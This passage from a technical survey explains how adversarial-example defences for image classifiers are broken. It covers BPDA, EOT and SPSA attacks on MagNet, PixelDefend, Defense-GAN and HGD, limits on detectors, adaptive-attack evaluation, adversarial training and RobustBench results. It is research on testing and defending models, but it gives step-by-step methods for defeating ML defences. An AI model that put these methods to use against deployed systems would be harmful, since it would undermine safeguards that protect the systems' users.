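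They also listed warning signs, two of which appear in Defense-GAN's published results. A white-box attacker can use any attack available to a less informed one, so extra knowledge should never make the best attack weaker. Yet FGSM examples transferred from a substitute network cut Defense-GAN's accuracy on MNIST to 88–94%, while white-box FGSM with the same limit on the size of the change left it at 96–99%. The C&W attack, which has no fixed limit, should also have succeeded almost every time, but it did not.

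### BPDA

Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA) gets around a purifier whose gradients are missing or useless. Let g be the purifier, f the classifier and L the loss. By the chain rule, the gradient the attacker wants is

∇ₓ L(f(g(x)), y) = J_g(x)ᵀ · ∇ᵤ L(f(u), y), with u = g(x)

J_g(x) is the table of derivatives of the purifier's output with respect to its input, and it is the only part that causes trouble. But a purifier should return an image close to the one it received, so g(x) ≈ x. The simplest form of BPDA therefore replaces J_g with the derivative of the identity function, which returns its input unchanged:

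∇ₓ L(f(g(x)), y) ≈ ∇ᵤ L(f(u), y), with u = g(x)

Each step of the attack then runs as follows:

1. Run the real purifier on the current image x to get g(x).
2. Compute the gradient of the classifier's loss at g(x).
3. Use that gradient to change x itself, and pull x back within the allowed limit.

Suppose a defence rounds every pixel to the nearest 0.1. A pixel at 0.52 becomes 0.5, and changing it slightly doesn't change the rounded value, so the true gradient is zero. BPDA instead uses the classifier's gradient at the rounded value, 0.5. If the loss rises with the pixel value there, BPDA raises the original pixel. After a few steps the pixel passes 0.55, the rounded value jumps to 0.6, and the loss goes up.

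In its general form, BPDA can also attack purifiers that do not resemble the identity. When computing gradients, the attacker replaces any part of the network that lacks useful derivatives with a similar function that has them. The forward pass still uses the real purifier, because using the identity in both directions would give the oblivious attack on the bare classifier. BPDA often needs more steps than an ordinary attack because its gradients are slightly wrong.

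BPDA can also fail against a weak defence if the replacement is poor. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) finds that the identity works fairly well for blurring and JPEG compression, but much less well for diffusion-based purifiers, which change even clean images considerably. In *Keep It Real* (2025), BPDA with a trained network as the replacement left a diffusion purifier with 69% accuracy on 100 images, about the same as on clean ones, but an attack using gradients through the whole purifier cut accuracy to 14.1%. Researchers still use the identity version as a test, for example in *PurSAMERE* (2026), which proposes another purifier.

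### EOT

Expectation over Transformation (EOT) deals with randomness. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues developed it in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017) to make physical objects that fool a classifier from many angles. They 3D-printed a turtle with an altered surface pattern, and an image classifier labelled it a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs.

Against a random defence, the attacker tries to raise the average loss over all the random transformations t that the defence might apply. The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, so the attacker can estimate it from k random draws:

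∇ₓ E[L(f(t(x)), y)] ≈ (1/k) · Σⱼ ∇ₓ L(f(tⱼ(x)), y)

At each step, the attacker draws k new transformations, computes the gradient through each, and changes the image using the average of these gradients. For example, if three draws give gradients of 2, −1 and 2 for a pixel, the average is 1 and the attacker raises the pixel's value. An attacker who used only the second draw would have lowered it.

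Carlini and Wagner's attack on MagNet similarly added up the loss over 32 copies of the reformer, but it used the same copies throughout. EOT draws new transformations at each step, which makes the attack less likely to depend on a particular set. One defence in the ICLR study randomly resizes and pads each image. Its designers tested it against an attack that used a small fixed set of resizing patterns and measured 32.8% accuracy. They dismissed a broader attack as computationally impossible, but EOT cut accuracy to 0%.

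If a defence is both random and hard to differentiate, the attacker can use EOT and BPDA together.

### PixelDefend falls to 9%

Athalye and colleagues attacked PixelDefend with BPDA, which avoids differentiating through the purification loop. At an L∞ limit of 0.031, or about 8 levels out of 255, accuracy fell to 9%, compared with the 46% Song and colleagues had reported. Adding PixelDefend to an adversarially trained classifier gave no more robustness than adversarial training alone.

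The test used PixelCNN++, a later version of the generative model, because a trained copy was available. However, a second group reached almost the same result by another route. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, used an attack called SPSA, which needs no gradients from the defence. It nudges the whole image in a random direction v, made up of +1s and −1s, and then in the opposite direction, and compares the losses:

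estimated gradient = v · [L(x + δv) − L(x − δv)] / 2δ

Here L(x) is the loss of the whole defended system and δ is the size of the nudge. Averaging over many random directions gives a usable estimate of the gradient. The researchers' own version of PixelDefend kept 75% accuracy against transferred FGSM examples, but SPSA cut this to 10% at the same limit.

Uesato and colleagues also tested PixelCNN as a detector. With a threshold that rejected 1% of normal images, it detected 99.7% of oblivious PGD examples. They then added the image's improbability to the attack's loss to find images that were both misclassified and probable. The detector caught none of these, and PixelCNN assigned them higher probabilities than the originals.

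### Adversarial examples among the generator's own images

To attack Defense-GAN, Athalye and colleagues searched among the latent codes instead of the pixels. For an original image x, they looked for the code z that minimises

‖G(z) − x‖₂² + c · ℓ(G(z))

where ℓ is low when the classifier mislabels the image. The gradient passes through the generator only once, so it neither vanishes nor explodes. Changing variables in this way is called reparameterisation.

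The search succeeded for every MNIST digit. The adversarial images were on average about 2.1 from the originals in L2 distance, compared with 1.45 for the undefended classifier. Because the generator produced these images, a perfect version of Defense-GAN would reproduce them exactly and pass them to the classifier, which mislabels them. This contradicts the defence's assumption that the generator's images are safe to classify.

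The real Defense-GAN resisted these images because its search is imperfect. The search starts from random codes and usually ends near the attacker's image but not exactly on it, and the small difference is enough to undo the attack. Athalye and colleagues therefore used BPDA to attack the actual search. They succeeded on only 45% of images, leaving accuracy at 55%, with L2 changes of up to about 4.0. Some of Defense-GAN's robustness therefore came from errors in its search, which defenders cannot rely on.

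Jalal, Ilyas and colleagues (2017), in *The Robust Manifold Defense*, overcame this obstacle in a version of their paper revised in 2019. They searched the latent codes again, but this time added random noise to the generated image and averaged the loss over 100 draws, as in EOT:

maximise E[ ℓ′( f(G(z) + σ · τ/‖τ‖₂) ) ]

Here τ is random noise, σ sets its size, and ℓ′ is high when the classifier gives the wrong label. An image that stays adversarial under this noise is likely to survive the small errors in Defense-GAN's search. Under the defence settings and limit on the size of the change that Athalye and colleagues used, the attack cut accuracy to 3%. With the original settings of 200 steps and ten starts, the search was less consistent, so the attack tried several noise levels for each image and cut accuracy to 5%.

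### HGD and the ordinary attack

Athalye and Carlini (2018), in *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, broke HGD by running standard PGD on the denoiser and classifier as one network. They limited changes to 4/255, a quarter of the largest change Liao and colleagues tested, and reduced accuracy to 0%. The attack could also make the classifier output a randomly chosen wrong label every time. Uesato and colleagues had already cut HGD's accuracy from 75% to 0% with changes of 2/255.

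Liao and colleagues had acknowledged in a footnote that their "white-box" attacks were actually oblivious. Athalye and Carlini replied that security against oblivious attacks "is not useful" and noted that many earlier defences had already achieved it.

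## Why knowing the defence is enough to defeat it

The attacks on MagNet, APE-GAN, Defense-GAN and HGD differ in detail but exploit the same few weaknesses. Short calculations show how most of them work.

### One network, one gradient

To an attacker who knows the defence, the reformer is just the first few layers of a larger network. Let r be the reformer, and let f measure how far the classifier's score for the true label exceeds its score for the nearest rival. The attack succeeds when f falls to 0. By the chain rule, which is also the starting point of BPDA, the gradient of the whole system is

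∇ₓ f(r(x)) = J(x)ᵀ · ∇ᵤ f(u), with u = r(x)

J(x) is the reformer's Jacobian, the table of its derivatives. Multiplying the classifier's gradient by the transpose of J(x) gives the gradient with respect to the original image. Suppose that raising one input pixel by 0.01 raises output pixel A by 0.005 and lowers output pixel B by 0.002. The derivatives are then 0.5 and −0.2. If the classifier's gradient is 4 for A and 1 for B, the gradient for the input pixel is 0.5 × 4 − 0.2 × 1 = 1.8. Standard software computes these products automatically, so PGD and the C&W attack work on the combined network without modification.

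The product could be zero everywhere only if the reformer blocked every change that affects the classifier. But the classifier still has to tell a 4 from a 9 after reforming, so some changes must get through, and the attacker can use those. Gu and Rigazio had recognised that gradients pass through preprocessing. Athalye and colleagues add that when the preprocessing is smooth and differentiable, these gradients are often all the attacker needs.

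The chain rule also gives a rough estimate of how far the attacker has to move the image:

smallest L2 change ≈ f(r(x)) / ‖J(x)ᵀ · ∇ᵤ f(u)‖₂

The estimate is exact if the system is linear. A reformer therefore protects the classifier by shortening this gradient, and a bad reformer can lengthen it. The chain rule shows only that the attacker can search for adversarial examples as easily as before. How close those examples are to the original input depends on what the reformer does to inputs off the data manifold.

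### A perfect score in training

Suppose each input is a pair of numbers (x₁, x₂), and all natural inputs lie on the line x₂ = 0. The classifier computes the score x₁ + 10x₂ and assigns label A if the score is positive and B otherwise. On natural inputs the score equals x₁, so the label depends only on the sign of x₁, which we take to be the correct rule.

Nothing in the training data would lower the weight of 10 on x₂, because x₂ is always 0 there. *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (2023) studies a similar case in networks with random starting weights. Each training step adds a combination of the training inputs to a first-layer unit's weights. If those inputs all lie in a flat subspace, the part of the weights at right angles to it keeps its random starting value.

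The input (1, 0) has a score of 1. The gradient is (1, 10), which has length √101, so the smallest change that brings the score to 0 has length 1/√101 ≈ 0.0995, nearly all of it in x₂. An ideal reformer would project every input onto the line, turning (x₁, x₂) into (x₁, 0). The score would then be x₁, and the attacker would have to change x₁ by 1.0 to bring it to 0, where the correct label changes too.

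Now consider a reformer that turns (x₁, x₂) into (x₁ + a·x₂, 0) for some constant a. Its output always lies on the line, and it reproduces every natural input exactly. The score is x₁ + a·x₂, so the smallest successful change is 1/√(1 + a²):

| Reformer | Error on clean training data | Smallest successful change |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.0995 |
| a = 0 (perfect projection) | 0 | 1.0 |
| a = 5 | 0 | 0.196 |
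| a = 20 | 0 | 0.050 |
| a = −20 | 0 | 0.050 |

Training on clean data does not favour any of these reformers over the others. Clean data has x₂ = 0, so the derivative of the loss with respect to a is 0 and a keeps its initial value.

The last row also shows how a test with an oblivious attack can mislead. An attack on the bare classifier moves the input to about (0.990, −0.099). When a = −20, the reformer turns this into (2.97, 0), which the classifier labels correctly with a larger margin than the original input. But an attacker who knows about the reformer can raise x₂ and needs a change only half as large as the one that fools the bare classifier. Gu and Rigazio's autoencoder showed a similar pattern on real digits.

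### Why denoising helps, and why it is not enough

Training with Gaussian noise does favour the right reformer in this example. The natural input (x₁, 0) becomes (x₁ + η₁, η₂), and the first number in the reformer's output is x₁ + η₁ + a·η₂. Because the two noise values are independent, the average squared error is

σ² · (1 + a²)

which is lowest at a = 0. With σ at 0.1, the loss is 0.01 for the perfect projection, 0.26 for a = 5 and 4.01 for a = 20. The smallest successful change equals σ divided by the square root of the loss, so here a good average result guarantees a good worst case.

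That guarantee weakens in high dimensions, partly because a single fault can have little effect on the average loss. Suppose the manifold is flat and has 100 dimensions. A perfect projection leaves the noise along the manifold in place, so its loss is 100σ². If the reformer also lets one direction off the manifold leak into one direction along it, with a = 3, the loss rises by only 9%, to 109σ². In the two-dimensional example, the same fault multiplies the loss by ten. The fault helps the attacker equally in both cases. If the classifier relies on the affected direction, the smallest successful change falls from 1 to 0.32.

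A fault can also occur in many more directions. *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (Khoury and Hadfield-Menell, 2018) emphasises codimension, the number of independent directions that lead off the manifold. If CIFAR-10 images, which have 3,072 colour values each, lay on a 100-dimensional manifold, there would be almost 3,000 such directions.

Random noise rarely moves an image far in any direction chosen in advance. MagNet's CIFAR-10 autoencoder was trained on noise with a standard deviation of 0.025 per colour value. This noise has a typical total length of 0.025 × √3072, or about 1.4, but it typically moves the image by only 0.025 along any one such direction. The changes that defeated MagNet on CIFAR-10 had an average length of 0.45. That is much shorter than the training noise, but it is 18 standard deviations in a single direction, which random noise would practically never reach.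 Because reformers are not linear, their response need not grow in proportion to the step, so a low denoising loss is weak evidence of how they will respond to a step this large.

### Errors on the manifold

Even a perfect projection would leave some adversarial examples unchanged, because some inputs that the classifier mislabels already lie on the manifold. The attack on Defense-GAN used such images, produced by the defence's own generator.

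Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, tested how far adversarial examples leave the manifold. They generated one of their datasets themselves by shifting, shearing, scaling and rotating the letters A to J in 1,000 fonts, which made this distance easy to measure. They ran PGD with an L∞ limit of 0.3 and searched for the closest image that their generation process could have produced. It was almost always the original letter. The attack had therefore moved the image nearly at right angles to the manifold, and a perfect projection would have undone the change. They found the same pattern on EMNIST, a larger set of handwritten characters, using a rough approximation of the manifold.

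Stutz and colleagues then searched for errors on the manifold by changing the settings used to generate an image, rather than changing its pixels directly. This was harder, and the resulting images usually differed more from the originals, but the search still found errors. The changes were meaningful, such as a bolder letter or an 8 without its tail. For real datasets, they had to learn the manifold with generative models, so some of the images found this way were not strictly natural.

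These errors are ordinary mistakes on inputs that could occur naturally. When Stutz and colleagues trained classifiers on more images, the test error and the success rate of the on-manifold attack both fell, while the success rate of ordinary PGD hardly changed. More training data can therefore reduce the errors that a projection leaves behind, but only by improving the classifier.

A very low error rate may still not be enough. In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) trained networks to tell apart points on two spheres in 500 dimensions, one of radius 1 and the other of radius 1.3. One network trained on 50 million points made no errors on 20 million random test points. They then ran PGD on it, but put the point back on its sphere after every step so that it never left the manifold. This attack found errors at an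 average distance of only 0.18 from points on the inner sphere. For comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

Gilmer and colleagues proved that this vulnerability follows from the geometry whenever a small constant share of the sphere is misclassified. In n dimensions, the average distance from a point on the inner sphere to the nearest error is at most about

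Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) / √n

where μ is the error rate and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. An error rate of 1% gives 2.33/√500, or 0.10. An error rate of one in a million gives 0.21, so making errors 10,000 times rarer only doubles the distance. The reason is that a random point on a high-dimensional sphere is nearly always close to any given equator. Even if all the errors sit together around one pole, the patch they cover extends most of the way to the equator.

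The result does not make adversarial examples inevitable. A simpler network whose form suited the problem learned a boundary with no errors when it had unlimited training data. But when the researchers started this network from a perfect solution and trained it further, its average loss fell while its worst-case loss rose, and adversarial examples appeared after 1,000 steps. Real images differ from points spread evenly over a sphere. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep-learning theory, describes the bound as a warning about geometry that probably does not explain practical adversarial examples by itself.

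### What a perfect projection would be worth

Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, calculated how much an exact projection could help. They assume a generator turns random codes into natural images. Let d be the distance from a natural image x to the nearest natural image that the classifier labels differently. If the defence replaces each input with the nearest natural image, an attacker has to change x by at least d/2.

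Suppose the attacker moves x to x′, and the projection returns p, the natural image closest to x′. Then p is no farther from x′ than x is, so the distance from x to p is at most twice the distance from x to x′. If the classifier labels p differently from x, then p is at least d away from x, so the attacker must have moved the image by at least d/2.

The guarantee was stronger in the two-dimensional example, where the attacker had to make a change of d because the line is straight. When the data have gaps, half is the best general guarantee. If natural inputs exist only at −1 and +1, the attacker can start at −1 and move just past 0, and the projection will move the input the rest of the way to +1.

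In Fawzi and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10, exact projection onto the generator's images would have substantially improved robustness. For an ordinary classifier with a 5.5% error rate, a change of at most 0.023% of the average image's L2 norm was enough to alter the label of a quarter of the images. When the changed image also had to be one the generator could produce, the corresponding figure was 0.48%. An exact projection would guarantee at least half of that, or 0.24%, which is about ten times the unprotected distance. This is an argument for reformers, but it applies only to images that fit the generator and only if the projection is exact. Even then, an attacker would need to make only a very small change.

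Fawzi and colleagues also proved a limit on the robustness of every classifier, with or without a reformer. Suppose that moving a generator's code by a distance of 1 changes the image by at most L. If no class covers more than half of the images, at least 83% of them are within 2L of an image with a different label. For their CIFAR-10 generator, a related calculation shows that a quarter of the images must have a differently labelled image within a distance of 10% of the average image norm. The limit still allows classifiers much more robust than those that existed. The theorem would apply to human vision too, and they suggest that if people are robust, smooth generators with high-dimensional codes must be poor models of natural images.

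### What a detector adds

If a defence includes a detector, the attacker must alter the image so that it fools the classifier and also passes the detector. Carlini and Wagner's attack on MagNet produced images that met both conditions, but a good detector can still reduce the number of images that do.

Rejecting inputs with high reconstruction error helps a great deal in the two-dimensional example. Suppose the defence uses the bad reformer with a = 20 and rejects any input whose reconstruction error is above 0.1. The reconstruction error is |x₂|·√(1 + a²), so an attacker can change x₂ by at most about 0.005. That lowers the reformed value by 0.1, and the attacker must change x₁ by the remaining 0.9. The smallest successful change rises from 0.05 to 0.90.

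The same reasoning applies to any reformer whose output always lies on the manifold. If the nearest misclassified natural image is at distance d and the detector's threshold is τ, the attacker has to change the image by at least d − τ. The guarantee disappears once τ reaches d. A defender can't set τ very low without rejecting normal images, and Fawzi and colleagues' results suggest that d is small for real classifiers. MagNet's small autoencoders also do nothing to ensure that their output lies on the manifold.

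Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved a more general limit. A detector here means a classifier that may also reject an input. It is robust for an image x at distance ε if it labels x correctly and either rejects or correctly labels every input within ε of x. From any such detector, Tramèr builds a classifier that never rejects and is robust at distance ε/2:

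1. Run the detector on the input x′. If it accepts x′, return its label.
2. If it rejects x′, search for an accepted input within ε/2 of x′ and return that input's label.

Suppose an attacker has moved x by at most ε/2 to reach x′. The search in step 2 must find an input, because x itself is within ε/2 of x′ and the detector accepts it. Any input the search finds is within ε/2 of x′ and therefore within ε of x. The detector accepted that input, so its label must be correct. A detector that works up to 8/255 thus yields a classifier that works up to 4/255. Similarly, an error-correcting code can correct half as many errors as it can detect.

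The reverse construction turns a classifier that is robust at ε/2 into a detector that is robust at ε. The detector rejects an input if the classifier gives a different label to any point within ε/2 of it. Suppose x′ is within ε of a clean input x. The midpoint between them is within ε/2 of both. Because the classifier is robust at ε/2, it labels the midpoint correctly, so if it mislabels x′, the two labels differ and the detector rejects x′. The detector may also reject some clean images that the classifier labels correctly, because the classifier gives a different label to a point within ε/2 of them.

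The constructions need no extra training data, but the search may be too slow to run, because it has to examine a whole region of a neural network's input space. The theorem therefore does not rule out a fast detector where no fast robust classifier exists. Tramèr argues that claims of high detection accuracy should still arouse suspicion, because robust classifiers seem to be limited more by data than by computing power. For example, adversarial training can already reach 100% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10's training images, but not on new images.

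Tramèr applied this test to 14 published detectors. The claims for 12 of them implied classifiers far more robust than any then known. One CIFAR-10 detector had a claimed accuracy of 75% against L2 changes of up to 2.9, which implied a classifier with 75% accuracy at 1.45. The best existing classifier had 30% accuracy at that distance. Most of the detectors had been tested only against fixed attacks, and stronger attacks later broke several of them. Defences with mathematical guarantees fitted the theory much better. A certified detector had 37% accuracy at 8/255, and the best certified classifier had 39% at half that distance, 4/255.

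*A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning* (Gluch and Goldwasser, 2025) compares detection with mitigation, which means giving a correct answer despite the attack. In its model, a trainer publishes a classifier and may keep some information private. An attacker with limited computing power then submits inputs, which need not be close to natural ones. A detecting defender flags inputs that the published classifier gets wrong. A mitigating defender may also flag inputs, but must correctly answer those it doesn't flag. Neither may flag many normal inputs.

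For classification, anyone who can build a detector can also build a mitigating defence, and vice versa, without much more data or computation. A detector becomes a mitigating defence if it returns the published classifier's answer along with its flag. To turn a mitigating defence into a detector, the defender runs it and flags the input if its answer differs from the published classifier's. Only one label is correct, so if the two answers differ, at least one is wrong. MagNet's divergence detectors use a similar comparison. The result does not remove Tramèr's search problem, because a mitigating defender can still refuse to answer, while Tramèr's classifier has to label every input.

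The equivalence fails for tasks with many correct answers, such as generating text, because two correct answers can differ. Gluch and Goldwasser construct an artificial task of this kind in which mitigation is possible but detection is not, assuming certain cryptographic tools exist.

### Secrecy as a cost to the attacker

A defender can reply that real attackers rarely know everything. Keeping the parameters secret makes an attack harder, because the attacker has to collect data, train copies and leave a safety margin. The gray-box attack on MagNet needed larger changes to the input than an attack on the undefended classifier. Gluch and Goldwasser's model also allows the defender to keep private information, so their theory does not rule out a benefit from secrecy.

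Kaul and colleagues use a secret more deliberately, in a detector that depends on a hidden string of bits. The detector checks for mismatches between two descriptions of an image, one from a neural network and one that depends on the secret. They tested it against an attacker who knows the design and averages over guesses at the secret while trying to remove the mismatches. It still caught 84–90% of the attacks on three datasets, compared with 97–98% in tests without this extra knowledge. The drop is moderate, but the detector's own designers devised the attack, and a better attack could lower the detection rate further.

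How well secrecy protects a classifier depends on whether attacks transfer to it from other classifiers. Fawzi and colleagues proved that, under their assumptions, if two classifiers disagree on 5% of natural images, they must share an adversarial change of size 2L or less for at least 73% of natural images. Secrecy can't protect a classifier against these shared changes if the attacker can train one that behaves similarly, and it stops working if the parameters leak. It can therefore make an attack harder, but only a test with copies of the defence, as Carlini and Wagner recommended, will show how much harder.

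### Testing against an informed attacker

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing defences, recommends assuming that the attacker knows how the defence works, and attacking the complete system, including any preprocessing. It also lists signs that an attack is working properly, such as many small steps doing more damage than one large step, and an attack designed for the defence doing better than any general one. Athalye and colleagues add that random guessing should not find adversarial examples that a gradient attack misses. Passing these checks does not prove a defence secure because, as they point out, the defender would have to show that no attack works.

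Adaptive attacks are attacks designed for a particular defence. According to Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, designers tested almost no new defences this way in 2017, a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. The paper examines thirteen recent defences from leading conferences, all claiming white-box robustness. Almost all had already faced adaptive attacks, but Tramèr and colleagues still cut the accuracy of every one well below the published figure, in most cases to that of an undefended model or another ordinary baseline.

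The successful attacks needed no new techniques. Many of the original tests had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence, without adapting it to the new one. Others had left out part of the system or used a needlessly complicated attack. The successful attacks were simpler, and usually amounted to gradient descent on the complete defence with a well-chosen loss.

A common fault in attacks was optimising a loss that did not measure whether the attack succeeded. Suppose an attack maximises the classifier's loss minus the detector's score, and the detector rejects any image scoring above 1. An image with a loss of 9 and a score of 3 totals 6, while one with a loss of 4 and a score of 0.5 totals 3.5. If both images fool the classifier, only the second gets past the detector, but the attack would return the first. The attack would then fail even with a perfect search, and the defence would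 look robust.

Against detectors, Tramèr and colleagues often used a different goal. They picked a normal image from another class and altered the original image until one of the network's inner layers responded almost identically to both. This tends to produce the wrong label, and it leaves little sign of the attack for a detector that relies on the network's internal responses.

No single attack would have broken all thirteen defences. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated" and need careful tuning to each defence. AI agents have since begun to do some of that tuning, including against MagNet.

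## 2017 to 2026: adversarial training as the alternative

Adversarial training changes the classifier rather than the image, by training it on adversarial examples generated during training. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed the idea in 2014, using FGSM. The version that Mądry and colleagues published in 2017, the same year as MagNet, withstood the adaptive attacks that defeated the reformers. However, it requires a lot of computation and protects mainly against the kind of change used in training.

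### The min-max objective

Ordinary training looks for parameters θ that give a low average loss on the training images. Mądry and colleagues instead minimise the loss on the worst version of each image that an attacker could make within the limit ε:

minimise over θ: average of [ max L(θ, x + δ, y) over all δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε ]

The maximum inside the brackets is the attacker's problem, and the minimisation outside is the defender's. Finding the exact maximum is infeasible for a large network, so PGD stands in for it. With the CIFAR-10 settings, one training step on a batch of images runs as follows:

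1. Move each image to a random point within 8 brightness levels of the original.
2. Hold the parameters fixed and take seven PGD steps of 2 levels each to raise the loss.
3. Compute the loss on the altered images, using their true labels, and move the parameters in the direction that lowers it.
4. Discard the altered images. When an image comes up again, attack it again, using the updated classifier.

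Step 3 treats the altered images as fixed, even though changing the parameters also changes which alteration is worst. Danskin's theorem justifies this shortcut for smooth functions, because it shows that the gradient at the worst-case image gives a direction that lowers the worst-case loss. Real networks are not perfectly smooth and PGD only approximates the maximum, but the loss on adversarial examples still fell steadily in Mądry and colleagues' experiments.

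Adversarial training needs a strong attack and a large network. Networks trained on FGSM examples with a large ε overfitted to those examples and had no resistance to PGD. Some small networks could learn from clean images but gave every image the same label when trained against PGD.

### How this differs from training a reformer

In the two-dimensional example from the last section, the classifier's score is x₁ + 10x₂. Ordinary training never corrects the weight of 10, because every natural input has x₂ = 0.

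Now suppose the classifier undergoes adversarial training with an L∞ limit of 0.2. The attack moves the input from (1, 0) to (0.8, −0.2), where the score is 0.8 − 2 = −1.2 and the label is wrong. To raise the score there, the training step increases the weight on x₁ and reduces the weight on x₂. Inputs with the other label change the weights in the same directions. Once the weight on x₂ reaches 0, only changes to x₁ affect the score, and the smallest successful change grows from about 0.1 to 1.

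A typical reformer's loss measures how well it rebuilds images and doesn't include the classifier's mistakes. Denoising would also solve this small example, but in thousands of dimensions random noise rarely points in the direction that changes the classifier's output, which is the direction an attack looks for.

Some reformers, including Gu and Rigazio's autoencoder and HGD, were trained on adversarial examples, and HGD's loss also used the classifier's internal outputs. But those examples targeted the classifier alone. Neither method repeatedly attacked the reformer and classifier together and corrected the weaknesses it found.

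### The 2018 re-test

When Athalye and colleagues re-tested the ICLR 2018 defences, adversarial training was the only one whose CIFAR-10 accuracy at a limit of 0.031 held up. These are some of the results:

| Defence | Designers' figure | Re-test |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 45.8% | 47% |
| PixelDefend | 46% | 9% |
| Thermometer encoding | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | 80% | 30% |

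Thermometer encoding replaces each pixel value with a row of 1s and 0s. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes six 1s followed by four 0s. The encoding changes in jumps, which shatters the gradient, so its designers built a special attack to get around this and used it for adversarial training. That attack was weak, so the classifier learned to resist only weak examples. Under BPDA, thermometer encoding with adversarial training did worse than adversarial training alone.

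Only two of the nine defences held up in the re-test, and both used adversarial training. One was Mądry and colleagues' method, which kept more than 70% accuracy at a perturbation limit of 0.015. The other saved time by reusing adversarial examples made for an earlier model, but its reported accuracy at the same limit was 16%.

### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Designers kept choosing attacks that were too weak, so researchers wanted a strong test with no settings to choose. Croce and Hein published one in 2020, called AutoAttack. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) lists its four parts:

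- Auto-PGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, tries to cause any error using the ordinary loss.
- A second Auto-PGD aims at particular wrong labels. Its loss is a ratio of differences between logits, so a defence cannot stall it merely by making all the logits larger.
- FAB, also aimed at particular labels, looks for the smallest change that crosses the boundary between two labels.
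- Square Attack uses no gradients. It tries random square-shaped changes and keeps those that help.

An image counts as correctly classified only if it survives all four attacks. For example, if one attack fools images 1 to 4 out of ten and another fools images 3 to 5, accuracy is 60% under the first, 70% under the second, and 50% under the two combined.

Plain adversarial training has held up under AutoAttack. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026), it gave a larger network 87.57% clean accuracy and 48.18% accuracy under AutoAttack. Nine years earlier, Mądry and colleagues had reported 87.3% clean accuracy and 45.8% under PGD.

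RobustBench ranks classifiers by their accuracy under AutoAttack. Because the attack is fixed, a designer could tune a defence to it, so RobustBench also accepts results from adaptive attacks and looks for the lowest accuracy anyone has found. Its rules exclude defences that use randomness or run an optimisation loop for each image, on the grounds that these often hinder gradient attacks without adding much robustness. The rules would exclude Defense-GAN but allow a single fixed autoencoder, which would have to stay accurate under attacks on the complete system to earn a place on the leaderboard.

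### Scaling up

By early 2024 the best CIFAR-10 classifiers had reached about 71% under AutoAttack. Bartoldson and colleagues asked how much further larger networks and more data could take them. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on up to 100 million artificial CIFAR-10 images, most of which came from diffusion models. They then fitted a formula for the loss:

loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

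N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training images. The first two terms shrink as N and D grow, but E stays the same. B and E both fall as the artificial images become more realistic.

The formula suggested that the previous record holder, a network with 267 million parameters, was too large for the amount of data it was trained on. A network with 79 million parameters, trained on more images with the same amount of computation, reached 71.59%, compared with 70.69% for the larger network. The team's best network was trained on 500 million samples, 10,000 times the size of the real training set, and reached 73.71%, with a clean accuracy of 93.68%.

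Further scaling looks much less promising. The formula predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, even with perfect artificial images. That is roughly the accuracy Bartoldson and colleagues estimate for people. They calculate that reaching it would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 leading chips of the time. Their best network took somewhat more than 10²¹ operations. An extrapolation across nine orders of magnitude is very uncertain, but the estimate would have to be too high by a factor of many thousands for scaling alone to be practical.

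Lack of suitable data is part of the problem. One leading network had 93.4% robust accuracy under Auto-PGD on its own CIFAR-10 training images, but only 73.9% on test images. *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) traces some of this gap to training images that are unusual or hard to classify.

An attack makes such images disproportionately harder to learn. Suppose the score for the right label is 1 on a hard image and 6 on an easy one, and a logistic function converts scores into probabilities. The classifier gives the wrong label a probability of 27% on the hard image and 0.25% on the easy one. If an attack lowers both scores by 0.8, these probabilities rise to 45% and 0.55%, so the hard image has an even larger influence on training.

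Lee and colleagues isolated the 10,000 hardest CIFAR-10 training images. Late in adversarial training, the network's robust accuracy began to rise on these images just as it began to fall on test images. They concluded that the network was memorising the hard images instead of learning anything general from them. Dropping hard images partway through training improved robust accuracy on test images, and the gain was larger than the corresponding gain in ordinary training.

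### The records since 2024

*MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024) improved on Bartoldson and colleagues' result within months by modifying their trained network. The method measures the mean and standard deviation of the values in each channel of the network, then replaces any value close to the mean with the mean itself. If a channel has a mean of 2 and the method ignores differences of up to 0.25, a value of 2.1 becomes 2 and a value of 2.3 stays the same. This is intended to block small variations that an attacker can use but that matter little for classification.

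This raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 73.71% to 75.28% and lowered clean accuracy by only 0.05 points. The gain deserves some caution because the values the method replaces pass no gradient back to the attacker, a form of masking that Amini and colleagues acknowledge. They report that the method also helped against attacks that use no gradients, and that an adaptive attack lowered its robust accuracy only slightly. They also found that it did not make an ordinary classifier robust, so nearly all of the 75.28% comes from adversarial training.

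According to *VanillaBench*, MeanSparse still led RobustBench's CIFAR-10 and ImageNet rankings in July 2026, when the newest model listed dated from 2024. (One of its figure captions puts the top CIFAR-10 score at 64%, but its own results give 75.28%.)

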